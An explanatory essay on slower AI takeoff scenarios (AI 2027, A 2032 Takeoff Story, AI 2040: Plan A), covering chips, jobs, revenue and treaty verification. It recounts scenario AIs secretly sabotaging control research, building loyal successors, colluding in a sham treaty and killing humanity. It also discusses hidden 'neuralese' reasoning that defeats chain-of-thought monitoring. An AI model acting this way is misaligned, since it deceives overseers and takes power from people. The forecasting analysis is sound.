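# Slower-timeline AI takeoff scenarios: what they assume about Chinese chips, jobs and the long-run outcome

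## Timelines, takeoff speed and what a scenario is

Some researchers describe the future of artificial intelligence as a dated story that runs from the present to a world with machines far more capable than people. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. It reaches that point in December 2027. In slower stories, the full automation of programming, or the far more capable machines themselves, arrive in the 2030s or later. Five or ten extra years leave time for much else to change first, and the slower stories differ mainly in what changes.

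### When, and how fast afterwards

Arguments about AI often confuse timelines with takeoff speed. A timeline is how long it takes AI to reach a specified level of ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from automating programming or research at an AI company to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone can expect a long timeline and a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

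Takeoff is usually measured from the arrival of the superhuman coder. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to *AI 2027*, says a company has reached this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's top coder. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, both co-wrote *AI 2027*.) The AI Futures Project's newer work, beginning with *AI Futures Model* (2025), instead uses the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder,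 since an automated coder only has to match the human staff.

AI research takes both coding and research taste, which is skill at deciding which experiments deserve the effort and working out what the results mean. A superhuman coder may not have much research taste. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, two of the forecasters guessed that the first one would have at least the taste of a middling researcher at a leading company, but the definition of a superhuman coder does not require it. Taste is also harder to train than coding, because programmers can check code against tests, but there is no quick test for whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

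Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would speed up the coding part of research about a hundredfold, but estimated that research as a whole would go only about five times faster, because people would still wait for experiments to run and argue about what to try next. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about how soon after AI masters coding it will also have good judgment about what to try next.

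To turn this into dates, they first estimated how long human researchers, with a fixed stock of computers and no AI help, would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then shortened that time according to how much the AI of the day would speed up the work. Their median guess was that humans would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better, and another 95 to get from there to superintelligence. But they expected AI to be multiplying the pace of research by 250 by the start of that last stage, which would cut the 95 years to less than five months. They estimated that getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year in total.

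The range around that year is very wide. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. That warning is fair, since their range for the last human-only stretch ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The median is better read as what they find plausible than as a measurement.

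The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it readable, describes the dispute over takeoff speed in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Skeptics of a fast takeoff argue that AI research needs computing power for experiments, and that automating the economy needs factories and permits. If both limits hold, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the proceeds to get a little smarter again, so takeoff lasts decades. *AI 2027* argues that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have. If that effect is strong enough, better software alone produces superintelligence while factories and laws have hardly changed.

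Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, so there are four combinations of early or late timelines with fast or slow takeoff. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) covers both late combinations, with one branch for each takeoff speed.

| | Fast takeoff (about a year or less) | Slow takeoff (well over a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding automated in the 2020s** | *AI 2027*: coding automated in March 2027, superintelligence in December 2027 | The slow end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range: coding automated in March 2027, superintelligence decades later, even after 2100 |
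| **Coding automated in the 2030s or later** | romeo's first branch: coding automated in January 2033, superintelligence by the end of that summer | romeo's second branch: coding automated in January 2033, superintelligence about 18 months away by default and reached in 2035 |

Eighteen months is slow only by comparison, and Alexander's skeptics have something far longer in mind.

The AI Futures Project has not settled whether a late, fast takeoff is likely. In the simulations behind its model, short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together, partly because both depend on some of the same assumptions about how much automation helps research. Kokotajlo was not sure this is right. Part of him thinks a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to cross the threshold will probably use it wastefully,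 leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

### A scenario is one path

A forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes and dates, while a scenario picks a single path and fills in the details. Each added detail makes the exact story less likely to come true. Eli Lifland described this trade-off between detail and likelihood in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He and his colleagues wanted their story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They wrote what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI turns out misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and how far governments get involved. On smaller questions they made specific guesses, knowing that each was unlikely to be right. As he recalled, the particular goals they gave their AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct. The detail made the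 story definite enough for other people to say where they think it goes wrong.

A scenario that always follows the most likely next step will leave out surprises. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event. The most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing strange happens, so the scenario never includes such an event, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. Lifland thought in hindsight that *AI 2027* probably had too few such events.

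A scenario that leaves out surprises also tends to show AI progressing too fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* compares this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Chip tariffs, a war over Taiwan or a strict new law could delay AI by years, while a lucky breakthrough can speed it up only by a limited amount.

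The same lopsidedness explains why the most likely year (the mode) can come well before the year by which the probability reaches 50% (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over the following decades. The running total is only 23% at the end of 2027 and does not pass 50% until 2030. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at more than three to one against superintelligence arriving by the end of it. Real forecasts had this shape in 2025, when the curves for general AI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 and had their medians in 2031, according to the MIRI essay.

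### The fast story

*AI 2027* follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its models for AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster as a result. Export controls and limited government support leave China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. China responds by bringing its best researchers into one national project, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model). A month later OpenBrain has its superhuman coder, and 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. AI overtakes the best human researchers in August and becomes superintelligent in December. Between those dates, staff find signs that the newest model is secretly sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone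 leaks their memo to the press in October, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model while DeepCent is two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The model designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor wins the trust of officials and soldiers. By the end of 2028 it is directing factories that make a million robots a month. In 2029 the United States and China replace their AIs with a joint one, under a bargain between the two misaligned systems that looks like a peace treaty. The joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and the resulting systems do what their makers intended. Humans survive, although Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's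 *Introducing AI 2027*, expected power in such a world to go by default to somewhere between ten and a hundred tech magnates and members of the executive branch.

The authors thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending. They added the slowdown partly so that readers would not overestimate how sure they were of doom. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The slowdown ending they published depends on a good deal of luck.

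In April 2025, 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year, but they did not expect all this by then in the sense that many readers assumed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates at the time for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and then earlier again. Alexander suggested in his launch post that readers treat the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians and reported the whole gap as a change of mind.

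"Slower" here means slower than a scenario that its own authors thought was somewhat fast. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, so a scenario in which AI automates coding at the start of 2033 is only two or three years behind his forecast.

### What the extra years change

Chips come first because China has no time to catch up on them in *AI 2027*. Its own chips are about three years behind the frontier, and its share of the world's AI computing power slips to 10% by August 2027. A country cannot create an advanced chip industry in eighteen months, since the machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers took decades of engineering. So China's leaders in the scenario can steal models or threaten Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. With another five or ten years, they could also build their own advanced chip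 industry. Computing power determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can carry out, so success could change which country leads.

Jobs play little part in the fast story, for a similar reason. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026 and 10,000 people march in Washington, but OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. It doesn't release a cheap AI that outperforms its own typical employee until July 2027, five months before superintelligence. Alexander argues in his *Takeaways* that this speed leaves no time for a popular safety campaign or a safety law, so a handful of people inside the companies decide the outcome. On a slower timeline, AI could spread through offices for years before it automates research. Unemployment could rise over several elections, and governments would have time to tax AI, restrict it or compensate displaced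 workers. Any of these might change the pace of AI development as well as its effects.

The third matter is the endgame, a scenario's account of who or what holds power once superintelligence exists. Extra years give researchers longer to learn how to control AI and diplomats longer to work out a treaty that each side can check. According to the MIRI essay, Kokotajlo has said he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it comes after 2030. But the same years give a trailing country time to catch up and both countries time for sabotage or war. A company with a secure lead can stop to test a model that behaves suspiciously without being overtaken, but a decade of Chinese investment in chips might remove that lead.

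How much the delay helps also depends on takeoff speed. Chip factories and labor markets change over years, so they depend mostly on the timeline. The long-run outcome also depends on what can still change after AI has automated coding. If superintelligence follows within months, each side has only the chips, security and safety research it had when coding was automated, and a treaty that isn't already close to being signed will probably come too late. If superintelligence takes several years, new factories can still open and governments can still change their minds.

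## The 2032 scenario up to its branching point

Both branches of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* share the same history from 2026 to January 2033. Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027* whom Astral Codex Ten introduced as a budding expert in AI hardware, wrote the story on three Sundays. He posted it as romeo in November 2025, partly to encourage other people to publish similar quick efforts. He calls it a very central story of how he thinks AI will go, but says it isn't well researched and that the endings are the weakest part. Only the forecast for Chinese lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon wafers, had even mildly informed work behind it, and by the time he posted the story he thought those dates were too early.

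Dean advises anyone writing such a scenario to start with what AI companies seem to care about most. For *AI 2027*, that was agents and coding. By late 2025, he thought it was turning models into products and making money from them. He then extended a few long-running trends, above all AI revenue, and asked at each stage whether AI could yet do all of a company's programming. He also advises writing two branches with different takeoff speeds, at the 30th and 70th percentiles of the writer's own expectations. If he followed this advice himself, he saw about a 30% chance of a takeoff faster than his fast branch and a 30% chance of one slower than his slow branch.

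### The deployment race

Companies in the scenario improve their products mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic check picks out the successes, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. This works well for math problems with known answers, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a slide deck is good or a meeting summary is useful, so the companies run short of feedback to train on.

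AI companies can get training data from their users. People who use an AI agent all day reveal a lot about its work through how they phrase their instructions, their tone, and whether they later change what it produced. The company filters these records and trains the next version on them. With 100 times as many users, it can collect 100 times as much feedback. A better product attracts more users, who bring more feedback and more money for computing power and staff, all of which improve the next product. Dean calls the resulting competition for users the deployment race and dates its start to early 2027.

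Once a company is the first to reach about 100 million users in a particular kind of app, rivals can hardly catch up. Many startups launch agents early but still disappear, because only a large company can make use of so much data. To serve customers quickly everywhere, the American companies build many smaller data centers around the world, and in 2028 they add more computing capacity abroad than at home. Chinese spies break into the foreign sites far more often than the domestic ones.

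The financial half of this loop is easy to find in the real industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes better AI bringing in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. This cycle doesn't need user data, so fast-growing revenue is no evidence that the user-data half of Dean's loop is working.

The recent history of the two largest companies is some evidence that a head start in customers is easier to overcome than Dean supposes. In 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was near $50 billion. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).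 These figures overstate Anthropic's lead a little, because it books the full price of sales made through cloud providers while OpenAI books only its own share.

He could answer that the advantage applies separately to each kind of product, and that Anthropic may have the most data on coding agents. But You and Bye suggest that revenue took off because coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. On their account, a jump in ability caused the growth in users, at least at the start.

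### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Dean's favorite trend is revenue, and the scenario's milestones are based on it. In the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of the top four American AI companies approaches $100 billion a year, almost 0.1% of world output. It passes $1 trillion a year in the second half of 2028. By late 2032, AI revenue exceeds $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output in 2024. These figures imply that revenue multiplies by about 2.5 each year until 2028 and by about 1.8 each year after that.

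So far the industry is ahead of Dean's forecast. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, and an estimate cited by You and Bye puts generative AI as a whole at almost $200 billion. By the end of October the two companies were at about $130 billion. If they grew about 2.5-fold a year, they could reach $1 trillion by the end of 2028 without counting the other two companies in Dean's four. They have at least tripled every year since 2023.

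Anthropic is targeting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to PYMNTS, and four companies of that size would together take in less than $1 trillion. But Dean's figure is a run rate for late 2028, and a fast-growing company's run rate at the end of a year is well above its revenue for that year, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

Tripling every year would bring AI revenue to the size of today's world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out, though they don't treat this as a reasonable forecast. Growth may come in spurts, each starting when models become good enough for a new kind of work and fading once most possible customers have signed up. How long growth lasts then depends on how many spurts remain. Dean's figure of $10 trillion in 2032 is far below what constant tripling would give, so his path already includes a marked slowdown.

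AI does much more of the work in the scenario than its revenue suggests, because it is cheap. In 2028 a typical business customer pays $3,000 a year for an agent, or about $1.50 an hour for full-time work. People used to earn between $15 and $150 an hour for many of the tasks it does. If AI is ten times cheaper on average, $1 trillion of AI revenue corresponds to work that once cost $10 trillion. Dean therefore has AI doing more than 10% of the tasks in the 2024 economy. By 2032 the share is about half, and AI is the most important issue in that year's American election.

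His revenue figures for 2032 don't quite add up to $10 trillion. Two or three consumer companies each have 3 billion users, each worth $400 a year in subscriptions, advertising, shopping commissions and devices, or $1.2 trillion per company. One or two business suppliers each charge employers $4,000 a year per worker for about 500 million office workers, or $2 trillion per company. Robot subscriptions bring in hundreds of billions more. Even at the top of these ranges the total is about $8.5 trillion, so smaller companies would have to earn the rest. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in a seven-year extrapolation, but he evidently got the $10 trillion by extending the trend and filled in the customers afterwards.

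### Hidden reasoning, teams of agents and robots

The jump to $1 trillion in 2028 depends on a change in how models reason. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, perhaps 100 in the largest models, and produces a word at the top. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model writes down an intermediate result, called a chain of thought, reads it back and runs through the layers again. Scott Alexander's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the alternative, neuralese recurrence, in which the model sends the top layer's result, a list of thousands of numbers, straight back to the bottom without turning it into words. The numbers can carry much more information than a word can, but people can't yet read them.

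Dean's 2028 models loop only a few times, because each extra loop takes a lot of hardware. But they can do more planning in one internal step than in a page of written notes, and they become much better at work where mistakes are expensive. Their developers can no longer read the chain of thought, which had been one of the main ways of checking on the models.

Something like this arrived about two years earlier than in Dean's story. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a design called recurrent depth, in which the model goes over a problem repeatedly before it answers. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The change is smaller than the one in Dean's story, however, because Astra still writes out a chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist,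 Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in today's leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the news introduction to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of an essay on the model. The original essay, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), offers a more ordinary explanation for the shorter written reasoning, which is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and has less to work through in writing.

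In the second half of 2030, agents in the scenario begin to work in teams. When agents can only be trusted with short tasks, running 100 of them at once mostly creates 100 results for somebody to check. Once they can handle longer tasks, a system can divide a week's work among up to 100 agents with a shared memory and get a better result in less time. Companies sell this for $2,000 a month. A person still has to give feedback along the way, especially on complex work.

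Robots also develop over this period. Dean sorts them by skill, from machines that repeat a fixed motion in a factory, to ones that can fold laundry, to ones that can do the job of a plumber or an electrician. A lack of training data holds them back for years, until realistic simulated worlds provide the data in 2028. Developers of language models already use about 100 times as much computing power as robot developers, so robot models can grow very quickly until they catch up. By late 2029, about 10,000 homes in San Francisco have a robot, as do ten times as many homes in China. Visitors are amazed at first and send a few videos home, but then lose interest.

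By early 2032 China has 200 million robots and the United States 40 million. Each country has spent roughly $400 billion, but a robot costs $2,000 to make in China and $10,000 in the United States. Only a tenth of the robots are in households. Most of the rest work in factories and on building sites, and they can do low-skill handling jobs and some delicate ones.

Dean says his robot forecast rests mostly on a hunch about simulated video, which he had already dropped as the most likely source of training data. He now prefers three other sources: simulated environments that programmers build with AI's help, people paid to wear cameras while doing chores, and warehouses full of robots whose attempts an AI model grades. All three take more work than generating video. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that a machine that learned as people do would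 largely solve robotics. Without one, he says, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes. In Dean's scenario, 24 million household robots are at work before anyone has invented a good way for AI to learn on the job.

### Why programmers keep their jobs until 2033

Although coding was AI's strongest skill in 2025, the story takes another seven years to automate it. In an entry for early 2030, Dean asks why and answers with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons, found that they were growing exponentially on its software tasks. Dean assumes that they double every six months, so that by early 2030 the best AIs complete tasks that take a person a full working month 80% of the time.

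But those tasks are tidier than real programming. They seldom involve a huge, tangled codebase or a long wait to find out whether a change was good. In the scenario, METR therefore builds a more realistic set of tasks. On this set, the best AIs can manage only eight-hour tasks, about a twentieth as long as on the earlier set, and that length doubles every eight months. The AIs are like an unlimited supply of interns. They speed up AI research by 40% overall, but it is often still quicker for a person to write difficult or sensitive code from scratch.

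The shortage of feedback explains the gap. Tests can show within seconds whether a program sorts a list correctly, whereas a month spent redesigning a system for training models produces one result at the end, which doesn't show which of the many decisions were mistakes. Automatic checks for such work are hard to build, and paying people to produce examples is expensive. Dean also assumes that AIs don't become very good at difficult tasks longer than the ones they have trained on. If they did, companies could prepare them for long tasks by training them only on short ones.

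Measured progress has been faster than Dean assumed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives METR's doubling time for software tasks as about 4.2 months since late 2024. Over five years, doubling every 4.2 months instead of every six makes the horizon about 20 times longer, which is also the size of the gap Dean expects between the old tests and real work. He could still be right that performance on realistic tasks improves more slowly, in which case the gap keeps widening. But his date now looks late beside his colleagues' forecasts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

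Progress speeds up in the last stretch of the story. On the realistic tasks, the 80% horizon is three working days at the end of 2030 and two weeks at the end of 2031. It reaches four months in October 2032 and then starts to double every month. In January 2033 it passes a year, at 90% reliability, and AI can do all of a company's coding. (Dean's summary gives 2032 and the full text January 2033.) Dean explains the acceleration by saying that, past some point, an AI that can manage a longer task has nearly all the skills needed for one twice as long. This is an assumption. If the six-month doubling of 2031 had continued instead, the horizon would have reached a year more than a year later, in the spring of 2034.

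### Two ways out of the data shortage

By January 2033 the companies have been short of good training data for seven years. The story branches on how the leading company gets around the shortage. In the fast branch a new algorithm learns from far less data, and in the slow branch the AIs collect data continuously as they work.

In the fast branch, the first model to automate coding, SuperCoder-1, happens to have about as much research taste as the company's median researcher, although nobody trained it for that. The company owns computing power equal to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips and had been using only 20 million for its own research. It raises that to 100 million, and a month later an improved version of the model matches the best human researchers. In April 2033 a still better version helps to invent what Dean calls brain-like algorithms, which learn as much from a given amount of data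 as the previous method learned from 1,000 times more.

The company spends two months working out how to make the new AI love humans, because the models that designed it have goals of their own. The company starts the training run in July. Within days the AI is better than top human experts, and by the end of the summer it is superintelligent. China's spies have the code for SuperCoder-1 but can't easily copy the model, because training it took more than six months and huge amounts of user data from the deployment race.

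Patel doubts that anything like this could happen. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he compares the hope that a million automated researchers will work out how to learn from experience to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. People have looked for that algorithm for most of a century, and he sees little reason to expect it from AIs that lack basic learning abilities. Dean's reply, in effect, is that SuperCoder-1, which has better judgment than any human researcher and runs on 100 million chips, might well find what people have missed. The branch therefore depends on good judgment coming as a by-product of training on code, and Dean says only that a "surprising amount" of it does.

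In the slow branch, the leading company finds out how to let its AIs learn while they work. Until then, companies had gathered records from users, filtered them and trained a new model in one place. The new method can combine what millions of copies have learned on the job without making the model worse. Other companies in America and China have similar methods within months.

In this scenario, the AIs have poor research taste in late 2033, at about the 30th percentile of a company's researchers. They improve by working alongside those researchers and are close to the 90th percentile by early 2034. Chinese AIs match the best humans in late 2034, and China has superintelligence in June 2035. Sabotage by both countries helps stretch Dean's default gap of 18 months to almost two and a half years.

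A country needs different strengths to lead in each branch. If one discovery sets off a takeoff that lasts a few months, the advantage goes to the country that already has the most chips, which in Dean's story is the United States. If progress comes from millions of AIs learning at work, he gives the lead to China because it has more robots, more researchers and more places to use AI, and because a longer takeoff gives it time to build chips. This reasoning is only as reliable as his guesses about what would hold each method back, which he calls naive and "vibes-based". For example, an algorithm that let AI learn on the job might also need much less data, which would turn the slow branch into a fast one.

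A reader's comment on romeo's post raises a problem for the scenario's branching point. In the scenario, AI mostly can't learn on the job until 2033, when the ability appears all at once. The reader found trillions of dollars in revenue more plausible if this ability soon works to some extent and gradually improves. In that case, the reader added, people might lose control to AI little by little, with no clear threshold until it had been too late for some time.

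Dean's account of the deployment race suggests how the gradual version could come about. From 2027, the companies in his scenario already train new models on what users do with the old ones, which is a slow, centralized form of learning from work. If they retrained every month, then every week, and then gave each customer's copy its own updates, they could get most of the way to the 2033 method without any single breakthrough. A government or company that planned to slow down once AI could learn on the job would then have no obvious moment to do so.

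## Other slow paths: an agreed delay, a technical plateau and slow adoption

In Dean's story, AI takes until 2033 to automate coding because companies run short of good training data. In other slow scenarios, the obstacle is a treaty, a loss of investment, organizations that change slowly, or a shortage of robots. Some of these obstacles would last much longer than others, since a treaty can collapse in a week but a hospital may need ten years to change how it works, however good the software gets.

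### A delay by treaty

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its six authors, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean, recommend the scenario but don't predict that it will happen. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree by treaty to delay it until 2040. AI gets close to automating its own research as early as in other fast forecasts, and the treaty then stretches the takeoff over a decade.

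Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the scenario's assumptions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good choices, but everyone else behaves as they really would, so other countries cheat whenever it benefits them. China's leaders accept the deal because they also worry about losing control of AI, and because they are behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

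*Plan A* predicts that AI will dominate the 2028 presidential election and that the winner will act on some bold plan in 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives considered. In Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. In Plan C the leading company spends its lead on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Plan S is a shutdown of AI research.

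Since the two governments don't trust each other, the deal has to be safe to sign even for a country that expects the other to cheat. Its first step is to control who gets new chips. The few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that can make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Both governments order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check that they do.

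The two countries then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies lead to many of the rest. By the scenario's estimate, this search would find 98.5% of them. All the chips go to declared data centers, which the other country's auditors may inspect.

The auditors also install monitoring equipment, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. Kokotajlo described the rules in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Research data centers publish how they design and train their models, while data centers that serve customers keep customer conversations private. Each government regulates its own companies and can see how the other government regulates its companies. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than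 $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data center.

Alexander thinks the equipment could be ready in one or two years. An earlier Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concluded that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing hardware built only for verification. If it takes that long, a president who signs a deal in 2029 will have to start with cruder methods, unless the work is well under way by then. The scenario allows for this, because the two countries first rush to put together a rough deal and improve it later, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

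### How many chips can go missing

Inspectors must account for a larger share of the world's chips as more are built. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that the danger comes from the absolute amount of hidden computing power. If a secret project needs the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, inspectors must account for more than 99% of the chips in a world that has 100 million, and more than 99.99% in a world that has 10 billion.

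Alexander assumes that China hides 1.5% of its computing power and uses it to train a dangerous military AI. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion (very rapid improvement as AIs design better AIs). This is one reason the deal has to achieve its purpose within about a decade.

Another team member's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. If China had a tenth of the world's total, that would be 5% of its chips, more than three times Alexander's figure. The same team member sees about a 20% risk that a secret project gets ahead of AI development under the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to act. These estimates are rough, and the team's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about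 secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Open research makes the problem harder, because a secret project can read everything the others publish. The co-author estimates that full transparency would leak 67% of progress in algorithms and data, along with 10% of model weights. If these two categories matter equally, about 38% of all progress would be available to a secret project. Isolating researchers and auditors from the outside world would cut this to 7%, but the public and most of the government would then learn almost nothing about whether the AIs were safe. The authors prefer openness, partly because a company has less reason to race for a better algorithm if it has to give it away.

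### Why the plan lets AI keep improving

Once the deal is in place, the two countries keep developing AI. From the early 2030s, they train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both raise at the same time and by the same amount. They pause around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost everything. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centers. The scenario's rough estimate is that people could trust AI enough to go further by about 2040.

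Plan A would not feel like a slowdown. The American economy grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, the plan allows the United States up to 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s in 2032. Plan A assumes AI will transform the economy so quickly that even its speed limit allows twice as many robots as the country has in early 2032 in Dean's story, which has no treaty.

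Alexander gives several reasons for ending the delay within a decade or two. One is that treaties break down. The New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 after years of tension over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let a university train a dangerous AI on its own machines, and inspectors can't watch every university. Wars and engineered pandemics remain possible while the world waits for AI that could help prevent them.

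One co-author of *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance that an international slowdown fails or badly degrades in its first ten years at about 50%. If the risk is the same every year, it is nearly 7% a year, and a 20-year deal has a one in four chance of surviving intact. The co-author considers this risk a bigger danger than secret projects and therefore prefers Plan A to a full shutdown.

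He also argues that what researchers do with the time matters more than how much time they have. Alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, which only capable AIs could supply soon enough. Research on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. If the world had paused to study safety before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers would have had to discard most of the results. A treaty also lets companies accept less efficient methods for the sake of safety. For instance, they could agree to ban neuralese and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

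He puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% if they impose a crude cap on computing power for ten years, and 20% if nobody slows down. The 95% figure applies only if the deal goes as it does in the story, so it leaves out most of the ways a real deal could go wrong. Kokotajlo is less optimistic, and sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A.

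### What happens if the deal fails

The world's stock of chips grows each year the deal lasts, and the co-author calls these extra chips dry tinder. If the two countries start racing again, they might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed, and AI would then improve much faster than if they had never slowed down.

The proposed solution is to build the new American data centers in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. The United States couldn't defend a site so close to China, but it could destroy the machines before leaving, and China could do the same in Canada. Each country would then fall back on the chips it had kept in storage, roughly as many as it had before the deal. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if Canada was chosen because it is a soft target.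 Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work out.

Destroying data centers would not eliminate algorithms, however. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal lets companies keep inventing methods if they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden methods almost immediately. In Forethought's view, a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and the number of companies and countries able to try would grow through the 2030s.

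The LessWrong reviewer thinks this objection puts too much weight on speed, because people would know more about aligning AI when the deal failed than when it began, and that might matter more than the explosion's speed. This is a fair point about a deal that falls apart slowly and in public, but it is less reassuring if a government cheats in secret, because a government trying to win in a week has little reason to spend part of that week on safety.

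### Who would sign it

Plan A's politics are harder to defend than its inspections. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman accepts that the United States and China could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but says this doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would reject the deal because of those concessions, while China would see any deal that preserved a large American lead as an attempt to hold it down.

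Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan half a deal because the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedure for reaching decisions. *Five counterintuitive insights* predicts that national regulators will compare their rules and negotiate until they match. That could work for small differences, but the two countries also have to decide together when to raise the ceiling on AI, and one may want to raise it when the other doesn't.

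A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that AI companies would stay private. The reader argues that if voters feared AI as much as they do in the story, some candidate would promise to nationalize the companies, which is easier to explain than a treaty. The reader also doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

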